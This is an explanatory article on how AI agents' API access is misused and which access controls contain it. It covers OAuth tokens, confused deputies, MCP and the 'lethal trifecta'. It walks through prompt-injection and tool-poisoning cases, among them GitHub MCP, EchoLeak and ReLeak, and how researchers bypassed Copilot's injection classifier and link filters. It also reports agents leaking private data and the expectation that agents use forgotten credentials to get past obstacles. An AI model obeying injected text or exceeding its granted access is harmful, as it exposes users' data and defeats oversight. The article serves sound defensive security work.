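# API misuse through AI agents' tool access: how it happens and which access controls contain it

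## What access does an agent have when it is connected to APIs?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing which tools to call until it has finished a task. A tool call is a structured request from the model that the surrounding software carries out, often by calling an application programming interface (API). An API lets one program request data or actions from another. Mail services, customer databases and code repositories all offer APIs, so an agent with suitable connections can read a company's mail, change its records or publish its code.

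An ordinary program calls APIs in ways that its developer fixed in advance, and a reviewer can inspect the code to see why it needs a given permission. An agent chooses its calls while it works, partly based on text it has just read, and it usually acts under someone else's authority. Attackers have used agents' API connections to reach data, take actions and disrupt services without permission. What an attacker can do through an agent depends first on what its connections allow.

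In a hypothetical example, a company gives its sales staff an AI assistant. The assistant can read and send messages from each salesperson's mailbox, and it can read the customer database and export records from it. It can also read files in the company's document store, share them by link, and fetch pages from the open web. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a similar agent, which helps staff with everyday work and needs delegated access to several data sources.

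### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a salesperson asks the assistant what a certain client wanted this week.

1. The application around the model sends it the question together with a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out the arguments that the tool accepts.
2. The model answers with a tool call: the name of the mail-search tool, and arguments such as the client's name and a range of dates.
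3. The application reads the call, finds the code that belongs to that tool and builds a request to the mail service's API.
4. The same code attaches a credential, a secret such as an API key or token that the service accepts as proof of authority.
5. The mail service checks the credential and returns the messages, or an error.
6. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model, which either makes another tool call or writes its final answer.

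Step 2 produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the schema the developer wrote and the result of the call, but not the code that runs in between. The developer can therefore keep the credential out of the model's context and add a check between the model's request and its execution.

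Developers can't always check a tool call before it runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own servers, where a single request from the application can trigger several searches before any response comes back. The developer can see those calls only after they have run.

Step 6 matters for security because the client's emails are now in the same conversation as the salesperson's question, and the model bases its next call on both.

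### Keys, tokens and scopes

When a service receives a request, it must establish who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorisation). Web APIs usually return a different error code when each check fails. A 401 means that the request came without a valid credential, and a 403 means that the credential is valid but doesn't cover the operation.

The simplest credential is an API key, a long string that the service gives to a customer and requires with each request. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* points out that a static key does not prove identity, since any person or program that holds it can call the API, and that it typically gives access to the whole API instead of selected operations.

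Sharing a password with an outside application is worse, for reasons listed in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012). The application has to store the password and gets far more access than it needs. The password's owner cannot cut off one application without cutting off all of them, and a break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects.

OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with a token. To connect to the mailbox, the sales assistant sends the salesperson to an authorisation server, which the mail service trusts to issue tokens. She signs in there and approves the access, so the assistant never sees her password. The server then gives the assistant an access token, which the assistant attaches to each request for the mail service to check.

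An access token is limited by its scope and its lifetime. The scope is the list of operations the token permits, expressed as strings that the authorisation server defines, such as the commonly used "channels:read" and "channels:write". The lifetime is often short, but when the token expires, the application can get a new one without asking the user again. It does this by presenting a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that is sent only to the authorisation server. A single approval can therefore keep an agent connected for months.

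The remaining limit is the audience, the service for which the authorisation server issued the token and the only one that should accept it. Scope limits what the holder may do, but not where. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig explain in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* why this needs a separate limit. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so if several services accept the same token, any of them can take a token it receives and use it at the others.

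Their worked example also shows that a refresh token can give more access than an access token. A user approves access to a calendar and a contacts service. The application then asks for a token for the calendar alone and gets one that lasts an hour and works only there, but the refresh token that comes with it still covers both services.

### Whose authority a call uses

The sales assistant's four connections do not all draw on the same person's permissions. A company could set them up as follows.

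| Connection | What the agent can do | Credential | Whose authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read, send | OAuth token that the salesperson approved | The salesperson's |
| Customer database | Read, export | Token for an account that belongs to the agent | The agent's own account |
| Document store | Read, share by link | Token that a connector company obtains and manages | The connector company's registered application |
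| Web | Fetch public pages | None | None |

In the mailbox, the agent acts for one person. It can read whatever that person can read, within the token's scope. When a colleague uses the same assistant, the agent uses a different token, which gives it access to the colleague's mailbox instead.

For the database, the agent instead has its own account, much as a new employee would. OAuth also lets an application obtain a token on its own behalf, with no user present. Everyone who uses the assistant then shares the same permissions. If the account can read every region's customers but a salesperson may see only her own, the database cannot enforce that limit. The assistant can then become a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it.

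A connector is the software and stored permission that link an agent to an outside service. Companies can build their own connectors or rent them. In *The end of credential sprawl for agents*, Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko (2026) describe how rented connectors work at their own company, Vercel. A customer registers a connector once for a provider such as Slack or GitHub, and the agent's code then requests a short-lived token whenever it needs one. The token acts as the application by default, so all users share one identity unless the developer has the code request tokens for named users. The customer also depends on the connector company to give each token to the right party.

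Many real deployments are cruder than any of these. NIST says people commonly give agents their own passwords, which leaves a service unable to tell the agent from the person. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates it. According to Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys*, a Postman survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives found that agents were already calling APIs in production at a quarter of responding organisations. About three in ten let agents use the same credentials as other API clients, and about four in ten had not worked out how to handle agents' credentials and identity.

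In each arrangement, the agent can do whatever its credentials permit, regardless of its current task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how little of that access a task may need. In its example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request, and the next request will need a different one. An ordinary app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs when the user installs it. The sales assistant needs to read only one client's messages this morning, but its token lets it read the whole mailbox and send email from it.

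Least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs, is therefore hard even to state for an agent. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public how an organisation can apply the rule when it cannot fully predict what the agent will have to do.

### The Model Context Protocol

Until recently, developers had to write a custom connection for each new data source they wanted a model to use. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) introduced a common format to replace these. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by separate programs called MCP servers. It has spread quickly, and in July 2026 its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

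The host, which is the application that runs the agent, creates a separate client for each MCP server. Each client is a component that connects only to its own server. If the sales assistant used MCP throughout, its host would run one client for the mail server, another for the database server, and so on. Each client requests a list of tools from its server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host then merges these lists into a single registry from which the model chooses. When the model calls a tool, the host passes the call through the matching client to the server, which carries it out and returns the result the same way.

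The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and passes on only what each server needs. This limits what each server can read, but it does not separate the services' data inside the host. There, the model reads the results from all of them and can copy a line from an email into a database query, as users often want it to.

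The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation optional. When a remote server uses it, the protocol's *Authorization* rules, which build on OAuth, require the client to send its token with every request. A server running on the user's own machine instead takes its credentials from the local environment. Many MCP servers also call outside APIs on the client's behalf. Such a server must check the client's token and then call the API with a different credential, so it makes its own authorisation decisions and can get them wrong.

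### Misuse, and how it differs from a mistake

Misusing an agent's API access means using it to reach data or take actions without permission, or to disrupt a service. Attackers can do this in three ways.

Attackers can steer an agent through prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The agent may read this text in an email, a web page, a shared document or the result of an earlier tool call. The attack works because, according to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models cannot reliably distinguish authoritative instructions from untrusted content.

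Anyone who knows a salesperson's address can put text in front of the sales assistant. If the model follows instructions in that text, the resulting call carries a genuine token that covers the operation, so it passes the mail service's authorization check. A developer can't have the model ignore every instruction it finds, because useful agents depend on some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a tool's description is itself outside text that changes what the agent does. In another of their examples, an agent asked to summarise an issue reads that it depends on a second issue and reasonably decides to summarise both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have poor means of establishing the source.

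Attackers can also steal the agent's credentials and call the API without using the model, since a bearer token works from their computer as well as from the agent's. NIST notes that keys and tokens are frequently stored unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Attackers can also use prompt injection to get the agent to reveal a token.

Attackers can also exploit a flaw in an intermediary's authorisation. A connector company or an MCP server may handle requests for thousands of customers and must keep track of whose data is whose. If it gets this wrong, an attacker with an ordinary account can receive another customer's data without deceiving the model or stealing anything. Campbell and colleagues warned of one version, in which a customer of a shared service uses a token on another customer's resources, and advised that tokens identify the customer as well as the service. The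 July 2026 version of MCP fixed a related flaw that let a client mix up two authorisation servers. Those servers should now identify themselves in their replies, and clients must check the identity before exchanging a reply for a token.

An agent can do damage without an attacker. NIST warns that agents with broad access and loose instructions may use tools or data in unexpected ways, such as by deleting entire datasets or codebases. That is a mistake, even if the loss is as great as in an attack. NIST also expects agents to find forgotten credentials and use them to get past obstacles. This is harder to classify, because the access is unauthorised but no outsider asked for it. In the service's own log, these cases may look the same as prompt injection, since each can appear as a valid credential and a permitted call. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out what the agent had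 read before it made the call.

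## Why can calls that are each permitted add up to unauthorised access?

Private data can reach someone who has no right to it even when every service an agent calls checks its requests correctly. The problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* gives the standard example, an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story", with some inessential details changed.

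### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, and a customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used, in a file in the system directory SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

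Hardy considers several repairs and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but some people might legitimately want their output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the compiler would need an update whenever a new one appeared. The debugging code was correct when it was written. It became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission, and to notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

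Hardy explains that "the compiler runs with authority stemming from two sources". It used the customer's authority for debugging output and its own for statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority to use for a particular file. In a confused deputy problem, one party chooses the object, but the program's own permission determines whether the action succeeds, and nothing links that permission to the party that chose the object.

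Tymshare first added a command that let a program select one of its two authorities. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and programs also had authorities unrelated to files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

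### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler relied on ambient authority, in which a program only has to name an object and an operation, and the system allows the request if the program's identity or role permits it. The program does not specify which permission it is using, or for whom.

Most computer systems work this way, and so do most agents' connections. When the sales assistant sends a message through the mail service, it supplies an address and some text. Its token lets it send to any address, and nothing in the request shows whether the address came from the salesperson or from a stranger's email.

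Hardy's alternative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would give it one for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and typing its name would not let the compiler write to it.

Hardy's team had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage, but their capability systems were usually smaller than comparable ones because capabilities replaced so many separate mechanisms. Hardy was by then senior architect at Key Logic, which had built its own capability-based operating system, so the paper also makes the case for the company's product. Hardy warns that systems which added capabilities to older permission mechanisms sometimes lost more from the drawbacks of both than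 they gained. Most agent developers have to work with such a mixture because the services they connect to already use ordinary accounts and tokens.

A developer can still apply part of the idea by replacing the sales assistant's tool for sending mail to any address with one that replies to a single conversation. The application would set the recipient when the salesperson opens the conversation, so the model could write the reply but not choose who receives it.

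### How far the comparison holds for a language model

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) call language-model agents "confused deputies by construction" because the agents act on natural-language instructions that may come from an attacker. Much as in Hardy's case, an outsider names a file or a recipient, and the agent's credential provides the permission.

Capabilities help less with a model, though. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code served the customer and which served Tymshare, and lacked only a way to express it. A model has no such fixed division because it receives the user's request and outside content in one sequence, as Willison notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). If a model holds one capability from the salesperson and another from the company, injected text may still lead it to use the wrong one.

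A model cannot call a tool it does not have, so Iyer and Babu's system hides a risky tool until the task requires it and a trusted step, such as a user's confirmation, has authorised its use. An agent that is only summarising an email therefore has no tool for sending one. In their benchmark, the system eliminated the high-risk calls that injected text was meant to trigger, and tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern.

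The protection failed when injected text could forge the authorisation, for instance when the body of an email could mark a recipient as confirmed. The system also can't prevent misuse of a tool that the user has legitimately authorised. If the assistant is allowed to send email, an attacker can still try to influence what it sends and to whom.

The attacker's position differs too. Hardy's attacker was a customer with an account. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, assumes a similar attacker in *Agentic AI* (2025), which defines a confused deputy as an agent with higher privileges than its user that someone tricks into unauthorised actions on the user's behalf. OWASP recommends checking that the user who submits a prompt has permission for the requested action.

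That check would help with the sales assistant's shared database account, but it would not stop a stranger who steers the assistant by email, because the salesperson herself is allowed to read her mailbox and send messages from it.

### Permitted calls in a forbidden sequence

Suppose a stranger's email leads the sales assistant to send customer records to an outside address. The assistant makes three calls, and each passes its check:

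1. It asks the mail service for the message. The salesperson's token covers reading.
2. It asks the database for the records. The agent's account may read them.
3. It asks the mail service to send a new message. The salesperson's token covers sending.

The company forbids sending customer records to strangers, but neither service has enough information to enforce that rule. The query to the database doesn't specify where the records will go next, and the mail service receives text with no indication that it came from the database. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions are authorised.

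The company also cannot ban the sequence, because a salesperson who asks the assistant to send a client a copy of the client's own record causes the same three calls. The legitimate and unauthorised cases differ in who asked and whose data is in the message. The host application can check this better than either service because it holds the full conversation, and it can do so with information-flow tracking, for example.

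OWASP calls this kind of attack tool misuse. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which introduced the list in December 2025, ranks it second, as ASI02, and describes agents that "bent legitimate tools into destructive outputs". OWASP's *Agentic AI*, which the project updated to match the list, defines tool misuse more fully as attackers using deceptive prompts or commands to make an agent abuse its tools while "operating within authorized permissions". In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker gets a customer service agent to extract valuable customer records and send them out through an automated email system.

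John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the work, gives another hypothetical case in the slides *Agentic Security* (2026). An agent has a tool that accepts plain-language requests, such as a request to clean up old items and report the result. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat current records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its permitted email tool to send the report and the affected data outside the company. Sotiropoulos describes such sequences as "in policy".

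The boundaries of tool misuse (ASI02) are loose. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* includes ambiguous instructions among its causes, so the category could cover an agent that misunderstands its user and deletes the wrong records, even with no attacker involved. The launch post cites Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, as an example of tool misuse, but OWASP's *Agentic AI* lists an Amazon Q incident as a supply-chain compromise because the attacker had put a harmful instruction into the product's code repository. Tool misuse doesn't require access beyond an agent's intended scope, and leaked credentials that let an agent exceed that scope have a separate entry, ASI03.

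### Counting the routes through one agent

To steal data from the sales assistant by prompt injection, an attacker needs an entry that brings outside text to the model, a source that gives the agent private data, and an exit that lets data leave. The assistant's four connections provide three entries, three sources and three exits.

| Connection | Entry | Source | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Incoming mail | Stored mail | Sent mail |
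| Customer database | None | Customer records | None |
| Document store | Documents shared by outsiders | Company documents | Share links |
| Web | Public pages | None | Web requests |

A web request can send data to whoever runs the site, even if the agent only meant to fetch a page.

Any entry can combine with any source and any exit, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Only two of them use a single connection for all three parts, either the mailbox or the document store. The other 25 involve at least two connections, and a company that reviewed each connection separately would miss them.

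Suppose the company adds a chat service where outsiders can post messages and the assistant can read private conversations and write to outsiders. The assistant then has four entries, four sources and four exits, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The chat service adds 37 of these, and only one of the 37 stays within the service. The danger of adding it depends largely on what the assistant was already connected to, as with the permission that Tymshare gave its compiler.

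Removing exits reduces the number of combinations. If the company goes back to the original four connections and leaves sent mail as the only exit, 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 combinations remain. If it also closes that exit, no combinations remain.

These numbers measure exposure, not the probability of an attack. Cutting the combinations from 27 to 9 does not make theft a third as likely, because an attacker needs only one that works, and the easiest may be among the nine that remain. For example, anyone can email the salesperson, but sharing a document with her may require an account or an earlier contact.

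The total also depends on how the company classifies its connections. The table does not list the database as an entry, but if text that customers type into a web form is saved in their records, the database becomes a fourth entry and the original 27 combinations become 36.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025 Willison, a software developer who had earlier coined the term "prompt injection", named the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. He advises people who connect tools to an agent to avoid having all three at once.

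The advice is strict because Willison knows of no defence that works every time. Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks. Willison considers that a failing grade in web security, since an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways.

Software vendors had promptly fixed almost all the cases Willison had collected in their own products, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But MCP encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers, and no single vendor can fix a combination that a user has put together. A single connection can also be enough to expose private data. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that an attacker might have written, read private code and create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others may be able to see.

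Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, turns the warning into a design rule. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty context, Meta says the agent must not work autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable means of validation. The limit applies to each session, so the same agent can have different pairs of properties for different tasks.

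Changing state means altering something in a connected system, for example by deleting a record or making a booking. An agent might read outside text and be able to access a sensitive database and delete records from it, but have no way to send anything out. This agent avoids Willison's trifecta but breaks Meta's rule, because deleting records changes state.

The sales assistant has all three properties and so violates both rules. Reducing its exits from three to one would leave only nine combinations, but it would still violate both. Meta gives the example of an email assistant and suggests three ways it could comply. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data, or send messages only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. The first option does not keep out all untrusted text, because a trusted colleague can forward text from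 a stranger.

Another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant, may request only web addresses from trusted sources, not addresses it has constructed itself. The same rule would limit the sales assistant's ability to send data out through web requests while still letting it read pages. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Text from the web is still in its context, but injected instructions can no longer cause it to send the private data out.

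### Objections to the two rules

Many useful agents need all three properties. When a client writes to ask about an order, the sales assistant has to read an outsider's email, look up private records and send a reply. Handling ordinary requests like this is much of the reason to have the assistant. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that people underestimate how much the combination restricts what agents can be used for.

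Meta's answer is human approval, but the company acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval is poorly suited to background work. OWASP's *Agentic AI* adds that attackers can flood reviewers with requests so that they approve them hastily. A salesperson who has to approve every reply might also decide it is quicker to write them herself. The rule therefore works best where the agent rarely needs the third property, or where software can restrict that property without human approval, such as by limiting replies to addresses already in the customer database.

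Attackers can also do harm without taking any data. In another of OWASP's scenarios, someone manipulates a booking agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one.

 

Willison's trifecta is about data theft and does not cover this. Meta's rule does, if the developer classes the booking system as sensitive. An agent that follows the rule can still give its user false information from a hostile web page, and Meta says the rule does not protect against spam, excessive privileges or the agent's own mistakes.

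Both rules treat each property as either present or absent. An agent that can read one conversation therefore counts the same as one that can read the whole mailbox, although far less is at stake with the first. Iyer and Babu use finer labels, rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, but they concede that these ratings miss tools that are harmless alone and dangerous together.

Meta supports its rule with hypothetical designs and reports no measurements of how it performs in use. The rule also relies on each new session starting clean, but many agents keep a memory between sessions. OWASP describes an attack in which false information stored in that memory leads an agent to misuse its tools later. An agent could read a stranger's text on Monday, save a summary of it, and load that summary on Tuesday in a session that has access to private data and can send mail. Tuesday's session would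 appear to have only two of the three properties unless the developer counts the agent's memory as untrustworthy input.

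## How do attackers steer an agent through the content it reads?

Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger's text can lead an agent to take private data from one place and release it through another. The best-documented cases are demonstrations, but in August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents. In indirect prompt injection, the injected text arrives in material the agent reads. NIST calls this attack agent hijacking.

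### A public issue and a private repository

GitHub's MCP server lets an agent work with code repositories on its user's behalf. Anyone can open an issue, which is a bug report or a request, on a public repository. Researchers at the security company Invariant Labs planted instructions in one and describe the result in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025).

A demo account had several private repositories and a public one. Its test user ran Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent Anthropic model, in the Claude Desktop application and asked it to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent read a planted issue, fetched material from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read it. The leaked material included the names of private projects, the demo user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

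The agent could reach the private repositories because the server works on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

Invariant concluded that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone with server-side patches. It recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and suggested limiting the agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product could enforce. That rule would have stopped this attack, but it would also block any legitimate task that involves two repositories.

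In August, GitHub (2025) updated the server to scan tool calls involving public repositories for credentials, but this would not have caught a salary. In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter, on by default, that removes text a human reader would not see, such as invisible characters, but it does not remove instructions written in visible text.

The December release also included lockdown mode, which users have to switch on. In public repositories, it shows the agent only content from people with push access (permission to change the code). With lockdown mode on, Invariant's agent would have received an error instead of the planted issue. It would also get an error for a genuine bug report from anyone without push access, so the mode is a poor fit for public projects whose maintainers want an agent to sort incoming reports.

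GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes a flaw later found in lockdown mode. A server that handled several users ran its lockdown queries for all of them with the credentials of whoever had connected first, which created a new confused-deputy problem in a feature meant to protect against one.

### Unread email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the emails, chats and files the employee can open. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of that data by sending the employee a single email.

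*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack that used an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee who received the email did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search could bring the email into the model's context along with internal material. Copilot followed the email's instructions and wrote an answer containing an image whose web address included private details. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent those details to the attacker's server.

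The data leaked through the program that displayed Copilot's answer. A review of Copilot's tools would have missed this route, because Copilot could not send email on its own. Microsoft had installed a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links and a rule limiting which sites images could come from, but the researchers got past all three. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, warned that the same technique might work on other chatbots and agents that look up documents.

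Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers did not have to do anything. According to Aim Labs, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use.

In December 2026, the same team disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published for the security company Cato Networks. Each attack again started with an email that stayed in the inbox until an ordinary request led Copilot to retrieve it. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. It adds that Microsoft had documented a block on outgoing traffic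 from Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment, but that the block failed.

Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made." Cato has an interest in that conclusion because it sells AI security products, but the findings support it. More than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a stranger's email could still enter Copilot's context and influence what Copilot did.

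### Connectors in ChatGPT and Claude

The security company Radware demonstrated a similar attack on ChatGPT, mainly through a connected Gmail account. ChatGPT used access the account's owner had given it. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that any service a user connects, such as Outlook, Google Drive, Slack or GitHub, can both deliver the attacker's instructions and supply the data to steal. The attack could also spread, because the attacker's server could send the same email to every address it got from the victim's mailbox.

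Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Radware researcher Zvika Babo told OpenAI about the problem in September 2025. OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published the findings on 8 January 2026.

In July, Willison (2026) described a demonstration against Claude's web-fetching tool. A hostile page led Claude to follow a series of links, and its choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer to whoever ran the site. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem itself, fixed it by stopping the tool from following links in pages it has fetched. A hostile page may still mislead the model, but it can no longer extract data this way.

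An administrator who blocks one way for an agent to send data out may leave others open. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows Atlassian's agent Rovo leaking support tickets and internal documents to an attacker, even though organisations can restrict its web searches.

### Tool descriptions from an untrusted server

In all these cases, the tools were legitimate and the malicious text came from elsewhere. An MCP server can also supply malicious text itself, in its tool descriptions. Invariant calls this tool poisoning.

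The host gives the model these descriptions along with the user's request, so if the server's operator has written an instruction into one, the model may follow it. Suppose the sales assistant's company adds a currency converter from an unknown supplier. The converter's server cannot see the mail server's data, but the converter's description is in the same context as the mail tools and can influence how the model uses them, possibly without the model ever calling the converter.

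A hostile email affects the assistant only if the assistant retrieves it, whereas a tool description is present in every task where the host offers the tool. The description also has the same format as those of tools the company wrote, which may make the model more likely to trust it.

Reviewing a server before installing it helps, but the server may change later. The Next Web reports that PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude and found that 931 changed. Most of those changes were probably routine updates, but a company that approved the connectors only once would not know what had changed.

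Dong and colleagues cite research in which altered tool documentation influenced which tool a model chose. They also note that a loosely defined schema field, such as one for notes or metadata, gives the model somewhere to put information the service does not need, even if the schema's author meant no harm.

### How often hijacking succeeds

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. Two often-cited figures, 11% and 81%, come from NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025).

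NIST used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. In each scenario, the agent encounters data containing an attack while working on a legitimate task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. NIST tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to such attacks.

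The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model, developing them on a random sample of the office tasks and testing them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The existing attacks were a fixed set, and a newer model may resist them but have other weaknesses. The testers could look for those weaknesses, as a real attacker would. They scored their attacks on tasks they had not used to develop them, so overfitting cannot alone explain the rise. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's setup.

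The 81% figure comes from tests of a model that its maker has since replaced several times. A year later, NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once.

One success is easy to get in so many attempts, so the differences between the models are more informative. Far more attacks succeeded against some models than others, and the more capable models were not consistently more resistant. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, while the reverse was less common. An attacker who does not know which model a company uses could therefore develop attacks against the most resistant one available.

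### Private data in an ordinary tool call

In NIST's scenarios, an attack succeeds when the agent carries out a task for the attacker. An agent can also disclose data while doing the task its user gave it. Dong and colleagues tested this in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, using invented people and a local program that captured each tool call without sending it anywhere.

The model had to prepare a product offer. It could see a person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but the test's rules did not allow any of these in the tool call. In most sessions, a planted memo claimed that the details were necessary, for example for compliance. The researchers combined six levels of pressure with four levels of privacy instruction and ran each combination once on each of five models, for a total of 120 sessions.

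The models put at least one forbidden detail into the tool call in 60 of the 120 sessions. When they disclosed anything, they usually disclosed most of it, with an average of 3.25 of the four details. Clearer instructions helped:

| Privacy instruction the model received | Sessions with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Use as little data as possible | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| Do not send these four details unless authorised | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
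| The same ban, tied to purpose and destination and ranked above any memo | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |

Nobody had told the models in the first row about the rule, so that row does not show disobedience. The models received a rule in 90 sessions, and 40 of those still ended in a disclosure.

Under the strictest instruction, the two DeepSeek models disclosed no data, while the three Claude models disclosed data in 8 of their 18 sessions. Each model had only six sessions under this instruction, so one different outcome would change its rate by almost 17 percentage points. Dong and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank suppliers.

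Across all four levels, disclosure ranged from 20.8% of sessions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's figure is low partly because the researchers could not recover a usable tool call in 10 of its 24 sessions and counted those as sessions without a disclosure. Haiku disclosed data in 5 of the other 14, or about 36%.

The study also cannot show how much the memo contributed. The lowest pressure level had no memo, only empty fields for the personal details, and Dong and colleagues do not break down the results by level. Some models may have filled in the fields just because they were there. In either case, a company's agent would have sent the data to the wrong service.

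### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose training reduces an attack's success rate to 1%. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1%, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 25 | 22% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

An attacker can make 300 attempts to steer an agent, with almost no effort, by emailing each of a company's 300 employees, provided that each employee's AI assistant reads the message.

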